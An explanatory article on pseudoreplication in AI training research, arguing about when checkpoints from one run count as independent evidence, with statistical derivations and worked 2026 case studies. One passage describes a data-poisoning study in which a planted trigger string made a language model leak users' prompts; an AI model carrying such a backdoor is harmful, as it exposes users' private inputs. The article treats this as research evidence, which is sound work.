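# Pseudoreplication in AI training studies: when checkpoints from one run are counted as independent evidence

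## Runs, checkpoints and what counts as one observation

Pseudoreplication is the statistical error of treating observations that depend on one another as independent repetitions of an experiment. The term comes from field ecology, but the error can also occur in studies of how AI models learn. A neural network such as a language model acquires its abilities through many thousands of small adjustments, and developers often save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. Someone who downloads 150 checkpoints from one training run can measure each of them, but researchers disagree about how much can be learned from them about other runs.

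### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A model is a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights or, in fine-tuning, from the weights of an existing model. At each step, the training program passes a batch of data through the model, measures the error of its predictions and changes the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. A run is one complete training process, from the starting weights to the last step. The recipe is the set of choices the developer makes (the data, the size of the model, the learning rate that scales each change, the number of steps). It leaves some things to chance, chiefly the exact starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes them. Training again with the same recipe and a different seed gives a second run of that recipe.

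A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step. Pythia-1.4B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, comes with 154 checkpoints from a single run. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists one at step 0, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The Allen Institute for AI has published 267 checkpoints for one of its models, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026).

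Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other because each is made by updating the one before. The weights at step 51,000 are the weights at step 50,000 plus a thousand small updates. File compression gives a rough measure of how similar they are. *ULPack* (2026) describes a method that stores each checkpoint by reference to an earlier one. Over the 143 consecutive 1,000-step intervals of Pythia-70M, a smaller model from the same family as the one above, the ratio of compressed to original size fell from 0.835 to 0.516, so late neighbours were easier to predict from each other than early ones. For BLOOM, another open model, halving the gap between checkpoints from 10,000 steps to 5,000 lowered the average ratio from 0.57 to 0.53. These figures describe weights, not behaviour, and a test score can jump while the weights hardly change.

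Separate runs are not linked the way checkpoints from one run are. Two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid weights. *SciCheck* (2026), which proposes a way to verify that a developer carried out the training it reports, has to work around this, because an auditor cannot simply repeat the training and compare the results. But repeating a few steps from a known checkpoint on known batches gives the same result, apart from rounding differences in the hardware.

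### Many samples from one pond

Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether an insecticide reduces plankton. She treats one pond, leaves a second alone, takes 50 water samples from each and finds a clear, statistically significant difference between the two sets of samples. This shows that the two ponds differ, but any two ponds would differ somewhat even without the insecticide. To learn about the insecticide, she needs several treated ponds and several untreated ones, because only the variation among ponds with the same treatment shows how much ponds differ for other reasons.

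Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. He defined it as testing for the effect of a treatment with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of chance variation used to judge the observed difference. In the pond case, it comes from variation among samples within a pond, while the hypothesis concerns variation among ponds. Hurlbert reviewed 176 field experiments and found the mistake in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

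He also calculated how often pseudoreplication produces a false result. In his example, an experimenter sprays one half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then compares the two halves. One half happens to hold 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50, and single samples within each half have a standard deviation of 8. Taking more samples from the same two halves makes a false result more likely. A test at the usual 5% level wrongly reports an effect 9% of the time with 10 samples from each half, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300. If the experimenter had assigned the herbicide at random to many small plots across the whole field, the rate would have stayed at 5% however many plots there were.

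The same structure appears in training when a researcher trains one model with recipe A and one with recipe B, takes 100 checkpoints from each, scores all 200 on some test and compares the averages. The 200 scores come from only two runs. By Hurlbert's arithmetic, if two runs of the same recipe settle at levels a quarter of a standard deviation apart (the gap between the two halves of the beetle field), a significance test on 100 checkpoints from each will show a difference 42% of the time. This figure assumes that checkpoints within a run vary independently, which they do not. Hurlbert used a separate term, temporal pseudoreplication, for treating successive samples from one unit as replicates, and he thought the risk of spurious effects was very high there because such samples are so plainly correlated.

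Pseudoreplication also occurs in computer science. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. He says the student has one experimental unit, observed a million times, and the resulting confidence interval can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

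It is still valid to measure a unit many times, or to study only one. Repeated samples give a better estimate of each pond, and Hurlbert praised experiments on whole lakes that had no replicates and, with minor exceptions, no significance tests. He objected to combining an unreplicated treatment with statistics that assume replication. Some recent training studies take care to avoid this combination. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, define their unit of replication as a training run from one initialisation seed and treat the run's checkpoints as repeated measurements of it. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) reports correlations computed within each run and then averaged over runs with equal weight. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) bases a comparison on ten checkpoints of one run, and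 lists the shared history of nearby checkpoints among its limitations.

### Three sources of variation

A score can vary between measurements for at least three reasons, and the error bar in a typical paper accounts for only one.

Test-item sampling is the familiar source of variation in scores. A benchmark contains a finite set of questions, and another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that one more correct answer on AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 questions, raises the score by about 3 percentage points. They also tested finished models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They varied the seeds that control a model's random choices while it generates an answer, and did not retrain the models. "Ten seeds" in a paper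 may therefore mean ten evaluations of one model or ten training runs, which support different claims.

Scores fluctuate between checkpoints as training goes on. Part of this fluctuation is a trend, since models usually improve, and part is variation around the trend that depends on which batches came last.

Differences between runs are differences in results when the recipe, the test and the number of steps stay fixed and only the seed changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured them in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, while fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training corpora, they trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, with seeds 42, 43 and 44. The seed set the order of the data and the random starting values of one of the small matrices that their fine-tuning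 method, LoRA, adds to the model and trains in place of the original weights. The corpus, the settings and the test questions stayed the same, and the model always gave its most probable answer, so any spread in accuracy had to come from training.

The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. Sampling error on a test of that size is ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variance as roughly twice as large. They seem to have compared the range with the ±3.4, although the two measure spread differently. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the standard deviation between seeds is about two and a half times that. By either comparison, the sampling error that papers normally report is smaller than the variation between seeds. Every effect of data or recipe that they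 had inferred from single runs was smaller than 7.7 points, and they withdrew five conclusions.

Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval around the estimate of 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 27.7, and the scores look more like two normal runs and one bad one than an even scatter. In the bad run, the logic score was 35.6, compared with the mid-fifties in the other two, and 41% of answers lacked the final line required by the prompt. Other measurements varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. So one quantity can vary widely across the same three runs while another barely changes. The comparison also leaves out variation between checkpoints, which would have to be measured separately.

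### Between-run and within-run variance

A simple model separates the last two sources. Write $y_{ij}$ for the score of checkpoint $j$ in run $i$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score that the recipe would give over all the runs one could make with it. The run effect $a_i$ is the amount by which run $i$ as a whole lies above or below that average, and the checkpoint deviation $e_{ij}$ is the distance of one checkpoint from the mean of its own run. The variance of the run effects is the between-run variance, $\sigma_b^2$. The variance of the checkpoint deviations is the within-run variance, $\sigma_w^2$. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that lies between runs:

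$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Knowing which run a checkpoint came from barely helps predict its score when ρ is near 0. When ρ is near 1, all the checkpoints of a run have nearly the same score, so a second checkpoint adds almost no information. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, is then far smaller than the number of checkpoints.

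Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, applies the same model to two rats, each measured ten times. The rats come from a population whose true mean is 50. The between-rat variance is 83.3 and the within-rat variance is 16.6, so ρ is 0.83. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true mean, and a p-value below one in a million. Averaging the ten values for each rat first leaves two numbers and an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. That interval is too wide to be of practical use, but it fairly reflects how little we can learn about all rats from two. Weaker correlations also matter. Lazic cites a calculation for two groups of ten observations in which a ρ of 0.30 raises the false positive rate from 5% to 37%.

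More measurements on the same rat improve the estimate for that rat only. Similarly, in the equation for training, averaging over more checkpoints from a run shrinks the contribution of $e_{ij}$ but does not shrink that of $a_i$. With a single run, the data cannot separate $\mu$ from $a_1$, because every checkpoint's measurement includes their sum.

The model treats $e_{ij}$ as scatter around a fixed level, but most scores climb during training, so applying it to checkpoints needs care. If scores rise steadily from 20 to 80 in every run, and runs differ from one another by a standard deviation of 4.4 points (the figure from the Greek study), the climb alone gives a within-run variance of 300, against a between-run variance of about 19. ρ is then 0.06, which makes the differences between runs look negligible. If we use only checkpoints from the end of training, where the score has levelled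 off and varies with a standard deviation of, say, 3 points, the same runs give a ρ of 0.68. A published intraclass correlation for checkpoints therefore means little unless readers know which stretch of training it covers and whether the trend was removed.

### The unit depends on the claim

Whether 100 checkpoints count as one observation or many depends on the claim being made. In Hurlbert's example of the same problem, an ecologist places eight bags of maple leaves and eight of oak at random within one small plot on a lake bed, at a depth of one metre, to see which species rots faster. The design is sound for a claim about that plot. To compare the species at that depth across the lake, the ecologist has to spread the bags over two or more randomly chosen points one metre deep. A claim about a class of lakes requires a sample of lakes from that class.

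Claims about training widen in the same way. A claim about one model, such as that the final checkpoint of this run answers 76% of such questions correctly, requires repeated test questions but no second run. For a claim about a recipe, such as that recipe A produces more accurate models than recipe B, the independent unit is the run. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, and distinguishes it from the observational unit, from which the measurements come. A recipe applies to a whole run, so checkpoints that share a history cannot independently receive different recipes. The widest claims concern training in general, for example that fine-tuning on a new language leaves accuracy unchanged. For these claims even the run is too small a unit, and 50 seeds of one recipe on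 one base model are not 50 independent observations, just as 50 bags in the same plot are not. Kirouane and Petrocheilos accept this limit for their own result. They measured the 7.7-point range on one configuration of one model family and call its use for other families an assumption.

Starting a new process does not always create a new unit either. Marosi and Antal saved checkpoints from models that had never trained on a particular skill, then continued training from them to see how quickly the skill came back. One of their analyses covers 312 of these continuations, but they branch from only 27 original runs, so the analysis groups them by original run. Fine-tuning studies have a similar limit. The three Greek runs all began from the same pretrained model, so their spread describes what fine-tuning does to that model. Measuring how much the starting point contributes would require new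 pretraining runs.

Researchers disagree about what to do with several hundred checkpoints from a handful of runs. On the strictest view, only independent runs count as observations, so each run supplies one number for the analysis, however many checkpoints it produced. Others hold that one run is enough for some claims, such as that a certain behaviour can arise. A third group would keep every checkpoint and model the dependence among them, typically with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates a general effect and allows for differences between runs.

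## The case for counting only independent runs

On the strictest view, the sample size for a claim about a recipe is the number of runs. Proponents can accept that checkpoints carry information, but they argue that nearly all of it is about the run the checkpoints came from. The model of run effects and checkpoint deviations lets us calculate how little of it is about the recipe.

### What extra checkpoints add

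Suppose a researcher trains $k$ runs of one recipe, scores $m$ checkpoints from each and averages all $km$ scores to estimate $\mu$, the score the recipe gives on average. Each score is the sum of $\mu$, a run effect and a checkpoint deviation, so the average is

$$\bar{y} = \mu + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i a_i + \frac{1}{km}\sum_i\sum_j e_{ij}$$

The $k$ run effects are independent, so averaging them divides their variance by $k$. There are $km$ checkpoint deviations, and if they are independent too, averaging divides their variance by $km$:

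$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

Only the second term contains $m$, so extra checkpoints cannot reduce the first.

The same result looks simpler in terms of the intraclass correlation. Write $\sigma^2$ for the total variance, so that $\sigma_b^2 = \rho\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_w^2 = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

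If all the scores were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/km$. The factor in brackets is therefore the price of dependence, and statisticians call it the design effect. Dividing the number of scores by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches $k/\rho$ and never passes it.

If ρ is 0.9, a run with 154 checkpoints, the number available for Pythia-1.4B, has a design effect of 1 + 153 × 0.9 = 138.7 and an effective sample size of 154 / 138.7, or about 1.1. A researcher who treats the 154 scores as independent, and estimates their variance from their spread within the run, will report a standard error about 37 times too small. The design effect accounts for a factor of nearly 12, and the remaining factor of about 3 arises because scores vary less within one run than across many runs. Ten such runs produce 1,540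 scores, which are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. Keeping only the last checkpoint of each run would leave 10 independent scores, so the other 1,530 checkpoints add the equivalent of about one observation.

| Assumed ρ | One run, 10 checkpoints | One run, 154 checkpoints | Ten runs, 154 checkpoints each | Limit for one run (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 94 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 33 | 3.3 |
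| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 |

In the top row, a single run counts as more than nine observations. The true figure is lower when neighbouring checkpoints deviate in the same direction, as they usually do, because the derivation assumed that deviations within a run are independent. A more basic problem is that the researcher has to know that ρ is 0.1 to use the top row, and she cannot learn that from one run.

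### Why one run cannot reveal its own uncertainty

The usual estimate of between-run variance sums the squared deviations of the run means from their average and divides by $k - 1$, where $k$ is the number of runs. With one run, both the sum and the divisor are zero, so the estimate is undefined rather than just imprecise, however many checkpoints the run has.

The Greek fine-tuning study illustrates the danger. Someone who had trained only the worst of its three seeds could have averaged a hundred late checkpoints and reported a score near 69 with a tiny standard error. They would have had no way to tell from those checkpoints that the other two seeds would score more than seven points higher.

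Hurlbert traces this point to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote that the main purpose of replication, "which there is no alternative method of achieving", is to supply the estimate of error against which researchers judge a comparison. Hurlbert also writes that extra samples from one experimental unit add no degrees of freedom for testing a treatment.

Runs of the same recipe may seem alike and still differ too much for one run to be enough. Marine ecologists once tested the effects of pollutants in huge plastic bags of seawater, usually with one bag per treatment, because they had compared four identically treated bags and judged them very similar. Hurlbert took the values from their graphs and found that by day 15 the amount of phytoplankton differed fivefold between the lowest bag and the highest. He argued that researchers should ask how many units each treatment needs, given how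 much units vary, and that answering this requires several units.

People who train models have an advantage over ecologists because they can start two recipes from exactly the same weights and often feed them the same batches in the same order. Krishnamachari recommends the equivalent for simulations, because the difference between two methods varies less when they share their random inputs. Each shared seed still yields only one difference. With ten seeds, researchers can use the spread of the ten differences to estimate how much the result varies by chance. With one seed, they cannot tell whether another seed would reverse the result.

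### Quantities that drift together

Many checkpoint studies report a correlation rather than an average, for example that a model's loss falls as some internal structure forms. Dependence between checkpoints shrinks the error bar and can also produce a strong correlation between unrelated quantities.

The classic example comes from Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two series. Yule imagined an enthusiast who credits both declines to the spread of scientific thinking, but he considered the correlation nonsense. It is still highly significant by the ordinary test, because it is more than six times the standard error of 0.147 that 46 observations would give if the true correlation were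 zero. But that standard error assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, and both series mostly drifted downward for decades.

Yule then built a case in which he knew the true correlation. He took two identical waves, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so that their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the two correlate at close to +1 or −1. Even when the stretch covers a tenth of the cycle, the most common correlations are the ones farthest from zero. Taking more points from the same stretch does not help, because they fall on the same nearly straight lines. Saving more checkpoints from a run has the same limitation, because the extra checkpoints come from the same stretch of training.

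Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces the problem from Yule through Granger and Newbold (1974) to Phillips (1986), who worked out how such correlations behave as the series get very long. For some series that wander without returning to a fixed level, the sample correlation seems not to settle on any value as the series get longer, even if the series are independent. The textbook example is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Each checkpoint is similarly the previous checkpoint plus some updates, but these updates also tend to push in a consistent direction, which adds a trend.

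Suppose a researcher studies a circuit, a small group of model components that together perform an identifiable task, such as copying a repeated phrase. At each of a run's 154 checkpoints, she records the step count, the loss (the model's prediction error) and a score for how fully the circuit has formed. The loss falls roughly linearly with the step count, with a correlation of −0.95, and the circuit score rises roughly linearly, with a correlation of 0.95. If the fluctuations around the two lines are unrelated, the correlation between loss and circuit score is −0.95 × 0.95, or about −0.90. For 154 independent observations, that would be 11 standard errors from zero, and she might conclude that the circuit lowers the loss. But the total electricity the run has consumed also grows with every step, and it predicts the loss better than the circuit score does, with a correlation of −0.95.

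She can remove the trend by fitting a line to each quantity against the step count and correlating the residuals. In this example, the correlation correctly drops to about zero. But this method depends on the shape of the fitted trend. If both quantities change in proportion to the logarithm of the step, quickly at first and then slowly, a straight line fits neither, and the residuals share the same curve. Without noise, they would be perfectly correlated. Removing a line also doesn't fix the problem for random walks, because their residuals still wander.

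Differencing, which means correlating the changes from each checkpoint to the next, does solve this problem. It turns two independent random walks into two sets of independent steps, so the ordinary test works again. Differencing also adds noise. If each measurement has its own random error, the difference between two measurements has twice the error variance, and the real change between neighbouring checkpoints may be small by comparison. A scheduled cut in the learning rate that moves both quantities at once will still create a correlation. Both methods also discard the slow change over the whole run, which is where the circuit's effect would appear if it lowers the loss gradually.

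Even after a perfect correction, the researcher still has only one run. She may have good evidence that loss and circuit score move together in that run, beyond their common drift, but they might not do so from other starting weights. To investigate that, she can compute the corrected correlation separately in each of several runs and check whether the values agree.

### Two worked cases from 2026

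Two papers report an inflated analysis of their own data as a warning to readers. In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) studied how to choose which checkpoint of a run to keep. Developers often score every checkpoint on validation data, which they hold back from training, and keep the best. Ahmadian tested whether a small or a large penalty for wrong answers in that score led to a better choice. Ahmadian judged the chosen checkpoints by macro-F1, which resembles accuracy but gives every class of image equal weight.

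The experiment used 45 image classifiers, trained with five seeds for each of nine combinations of dataset and training condition. Ahmadian selected a checkpoint from every run twice, once by keeping the best checkpoint overall and once by simulating an early stop, which produced 90 comparisons for each of the two scoring rules. The original plan was to test all 90 as independent pairs, and when they are tested that way, the larger penalty is significantly better.

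The two selections come from the same trained run, so the 90 pairs come from at most 45 runs. Ahmadian's preferred analysis goes further than using one value per run, averaging all ten differences within each combination of dataset and condition and treating that average as a single observation. This suits a claim meant to hold beyond one dataset. The main test uses eight of the nine combinations because Ahmadian added the ninth after fixing the design.

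| Scoring rule | Count | Advantage of larger penalty (macro-F1) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 90 pairs | 0.0031 | – | 0.017 |
| Brier | 8 combinations | 0.0036 | −0.0020 to 0.0092 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 90 pairs | 0.0029 | – | 0.017 |
| Logarithmic | 8 combinations | 0.0034 | −0.0011 to 0.0078 | 0.125 |

The estimated advantage is nearly the same under both counts, but the p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.50 or 0.125. Ahmadian estimates that the first count overstates the sample about tenfold, with a factor of two from the double reading and five from the seeds. The paper includes no test on the 45 runs themselves, so it does not show how much of the change comes from the double reading alone.

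The reported figures suggest that the evidence was thin. The test ranks the differences and ignores pairs that tie. A statistic of 18 on the 90 pairs matches a p-value of 0.017 only if about 15 pairs differed. If the two readings of a run usually moved together, the significant result depended on perhaps eight runs.

The better analysis leaves open whether the penalty is useful. For the Brier score, only three of the eight combinations differed, and with three differences its test cannot return a p-value below 0.25. Ahmadian also treats the question as open, and considers even eight a generous count because the combinations come from only two datasets. Ahmadian chose the flawed test before seeing any results, but while planning an analysis in advance guards against picking a flattering test afterwards, it does not correct a wrong count.

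Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) encountered the same inflation within single checkpoints in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They fine-tuned four language models on three kinds of example answers: helpful, harmless and a mixture. At each checkpoint they recorded the model's internal state for each of 250 prompts, which gave a cloud of 250 points. Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud by tracking which clumps and loops appear as you link points at greater and greater distances.

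Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 160 points from each cloud to see how much the description depended on the choice of prompts. Any two subsamples from the same cloud share about 102 points on average. When they treated the subsamples as independent and tested for differences between the three kinds of training at the final checkpoint, the p-values fell far below 0.05. They present this as an example of pseudoreplication and base their conclusions on effect sizes instead.

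They also tried a test on whole runs. It measures how far apart the three training histories lie, then shuffles the labels "helpful", "harmless" and "mixed" among the runs to see how often chance gives a separation as large. With one run per label, every shuffle gives the same number, because relabeling the histories doesn't change the distances between them. The test therefore can't be used to judge whether the separation exceeds chance, which again would require an estimate of the variance between runs with the same label.

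Malhotra and colleagues then trained three seeds per label for three of the models, which made the test possible. The p-values were 0.998, 0.92 and 0.93, so the labels made no detectable difference. The differences at the final checkpoint could still be real, since the repeated runs cover only an early window of training, the first 50 steps for the smaller models. But they come from one run per label, so their intervals cannot include the variation between seeds. The paper has stronger evidence that the shape of the cloud changes in a burst early in fine-tuning and then settles, because this happened along nearly the same curve for every seed and label in all three models.

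### One number per run

Proponents of this view prefer to reduce each run to a single number before doing any statistics. In the playbook for engineering papers, Krishnamachari calls this the safe default for a student project. In his example, a student who has simulated a million packets in one run should instead run 30 simulations, compute the mean delay for each and analyze those 30 means.

The method only requires the runs to be independent of one another. The researcher does not need to know ρ, how quickly the resemblance between checkpoints fades with distance, or whether deviations within a run are independent. A run's mean over $m$ checkpoints has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$, and dividing by $k$ gives the variance of the overall average, as in the derivation above. The observed spread among the run means therefore already includes both sources of variation in the right proportion.

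The one number that represents a run can be its final score, its average score over the last ten checkpoints, the step at which a score first passes some threshold, or the corrected correlation between loss and circuit score. The same procedure can therefore be used for claims about how training unfolds. However, 154 checkpoints can be summarized in many ways, and some summaries will look better than others by luck. Krishnamachari advises naming one primary measure before the experiment and keeping to it. He also recommends plotting the individual values when there are 20 or fewer, which would show, for instance, whether the runs fall into two distinct groups, neither of which is described by the overall mean.

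His rules of thumb are a practical minimum of ten seeds, a comfortable number of 30, and more for measures of rare extremes. If runs differ by a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, ten of them give a 95% interval of about ±3 points around the mean.

Krishnamachari also accepts other methods for nested data. One is a bootstrap that resamples whole runs. It repeatedly draws runs at random from those available, with repeats allowed, recomputes the result each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. He warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow with fewer than about eight units. With one run, every draw returns the same run and the spread is zero. He also allows regressions that model each level of variation, though he thinks averaging first is almost always the right start for a student paper. Hurlbert says elaborate nested analyses are no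 more powerful than simpler ones for detecting a treatment effect and leave more room for mistakes.

### The objection from cost

Pretraining a large language model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and no developer will do it ten times to obtain an error bar. If only repeated runs count as evidence, it seems impossible to learn anything general from the most capable models.

Hurlbert accepted the premise of this objection decades ago. He wrote that when replication is very expensive, an unreplicated experiment may be the best or only option, as long as significance tests do not give its tentative conclusions "an unmerited veneer of rigor". The formula for effective sample size includes the number of runs, the number of checkpoints and ρ, but not cost, so an expensive run still counts as one run. Its developer can describe what happened in as much detail as the checkpoints allow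 and make firm claims about that model, but cannot calculate a valid p-value for the recipe from that run alone.

Small models cost less to train, and training one ten times with the same recipe gives a proper estimate of how much small runs vary. Applying that estimate to a large model assumes that large runs vary by a similar amount, and the researcher should state that assumption.

Cost is also a weaker excuse for not repeating runs in fine-tuning, where many checkpoint studies take place. Malhotra and colleagues ran their experiments on a single desktop-class workstation. To save effort, they repeated only the early steps with new seeds, so they replicated the early burst but not the final differences. A group that has the budget for twelve runs may try twelve recipes once each or two recipes six times each. The first plan gives a ranking that might be due to the choice of seeds. The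 second tests far fewer recipes, but it can show whether one beats the other.

Twenty years after he named pseudoreplication, Hurlbert acknowledged a limit to his strict view. He noted that some types of experiment without replicated treatments allow valid tests for a treatment effect.

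## The case that one run can be enough

Hurlbert's *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* gives two examples of tests in which each treatment is applied to only one plot. In the first, a fertiliser trial uses a different dose on every plot. If the researcher fits a straight line to the yields, the slope shows the effect and the scatter around the line estimates the error. In the second, a trial combines two factors, say fertiliser and irrigation, with one plot for each combination. If the factors act separately, the variation that remains after subtracting both effects is error. If the response to dose isn't a straight line, or the two factors interact, the estimate of error tends to be too large, which makes the test more likely to miss a real effect.

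This means a group with a budget for twelve runs can instead cross four training corpora with three learning rates and train each combination once. The average for each corpus then comes from three runs, and six degrees of freedom remain for estimating error. This design still needs all twelve runs, but some researchers think one run can be enough.

### What one model does, and what can happen

Many questions about AI concern one particular model. Users of a deployed chatbot, for example, want to know what that chatbot does. If researchers trained another model with the same recipe and a different seed, they would be studying a model that nobody uses.

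The history of that model also concerns only one run, so the run's checkpoints are the right evidence for it. If a behaviour is absent at every checkpoint up to step 40,000 and present from step 41,000 on, the model acquired it somewhere between those steps, and extra checkpoints there would narrow the range.

One run can also show that something is possible. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on text that included a planted trigger, a string of unusual characters followed by a copy of the user's prompt. The finished model leaked a far larger share of prompts when the trigger was present. So this kind of poisoning can work on a model of this size, even if it fails in later runs.

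By the same logic, one run can refute a general claim. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word although it had never seen them in that form. This refutes the seemingly plausible claim that a model can recite a text only if that exact text was in its training data.

These claims are narrow. A behaviour that appears in only one run in twenty has a 5% chance of appearing in the first run, so a single positive case is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. A single negative case is also weak evidence that the behaviour can't occur. It's also easy to go from showing that a behaviour can arise to claiming that the planted text caused it. The causal claim needs a comparison, which Bordt and Pawelczyk had in a model trained without the planted text. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that models learn to refuse before they learn to deceive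 because one model did.

### Checkpoint noise as a substitute for seed noise

A claim about a recipe does depend on between-run variance. One run can't measure that variance, but the scatter among its last checkpoints might give a good estimate. The best evidence for this comes from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of which benchmarks developers can trust when they compare training corpora on small models and apply the choice to a large one. It defines a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models in a set, and its noise as the random fluctuation of its scores, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models ranked two corpora in the same order as large ones.

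To decide how to measure noise, they trained ten models of about a billion parameters with different starting weights and ten more with different data orders, and evaluated about 3,200 checkpoints. For each run, they averaged a benchmark's scores over the last 20 checkpoints. They defined seed noise as the standard deviation of these averages across the first ten runs, and data-order noise as the standard deviation across the other ten. They also measured how much scores changed from one checkpoint to the next over a whole run, and how much scores varied over the final checkpoints.

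That last measure correlated closely with the others. Its R², the share of variation two measures have in common, was 0.82 with seed noise, 0.86 with data-order noise and 0.95 with the jumps over the whole run. Heineman and colleagues therefore adopted the relative standard deviation of the final checkpoints as their measure of noise. It requires no extra training, whereas their twenty runs took 23,000 GPU-hours. They consider repeated runs of large models too expensive.

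The correlations show that, across benchmarks, those whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds. That is what a developer needs to know to choose a reliable benchmark. But the correlations don't show how large seed noise is relative to checkpoint noise. They would be perfect if seed noise were three times checkpoint noise on every benchmark, or a third of it. Some of the agreement also arises because both measures use the same questions and divide by the average score, so a benchmark with few questions or very low scores will look noisy on both.

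Calculating an error bar requires the size of the noise. The appendix to *Signal and Noise* plots seed noise against checkpoint noise, but it has no table or ratio comparing their magnitudes. Heineman and colleagues also averaged 20 checkpoints before computing seed noise, which removed most of the checkpoint scatter from it. In the notation of the earlier model, their seed noise is close to $\sigma_b$, and their checkpoint noise estimates $\sigma_w$.

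Let $c = \sigma_b/\sigma_w$. The score of one final checkpoint estimates the recipe's average score with variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$, so its standard error is $\sigma_w\sqrt{1+c^2}$, where $\sigma_w$ is the checkpoint noise. If the developer averages the last 20 checkpoints and treats them as independent, the reported standard error is $\sigma_w/\sqrt{20}$. The correct one is $\sqrt{1+20c^2}$ times as large.

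| Ratio of seed noise to checkpoint noise ($c$) | Error bar too small by a factor of: one final checkpoint | Error bar too small by a factor of: average of last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Averaging is still worthwhile. In *Signal and Noise*, it raised the share of correct decisions about corpora from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean score across all 30 benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues point out that averaging reduces only one of many sources of noise.

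Checkpoint noise can be hard to estimate. To decide how many checkpoints to use, Heineman and colleagues assumed that checkpoint scores are independent and normally distributed. They checked the result by drawing random subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation of five checkpoints was practically never within 20% of the standard deviation of all 30, and in 83% of draws it was less than twice as large. The chance that five random checkpoints out of 30 leave out one particular checkpoint is also 83%, so a single odd checkpoint probably accounts for most of the measured noise on that benchmark.

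A developer could make the argument more carefully by measuring the ratio $c$ on small models, separately for each benchmark, and multiplying the checkpoint noise of one large run by $c$. The developer could estimate these ratios for one model size from the twenty runs in *Signal and Noise*, though a standard deviation from ten runs has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The developer would also have to assume that the ratio stays the same as models grow.

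### Many experiments inside one run

Researchers can also get more evidence from a single run by randomising something smaller than the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk conducted ten experiments in one training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaced 1.8% of the text with material for the experiments.

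One experiment tested whether an outsider could tell which texts a model had trained on. Bordt and Pawelczyk split 8,000 artificial conversations at random into two equal groups. They added one group to the training data unchanged and the other with a rare token at the end of each conversation, and they kept 4,000 more conversations out of training. After a single exposure, the model's loss was a useful sign of which conversations with the rare token it had trained on, but not of which unchanged ones.

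Each conversation received its treatment independently, so for this question the conversation is the experimental unit, like the small plots in the sound version of Hurlbert's beetle study. The study therefore has thousands of replicates, even though there was only one run.

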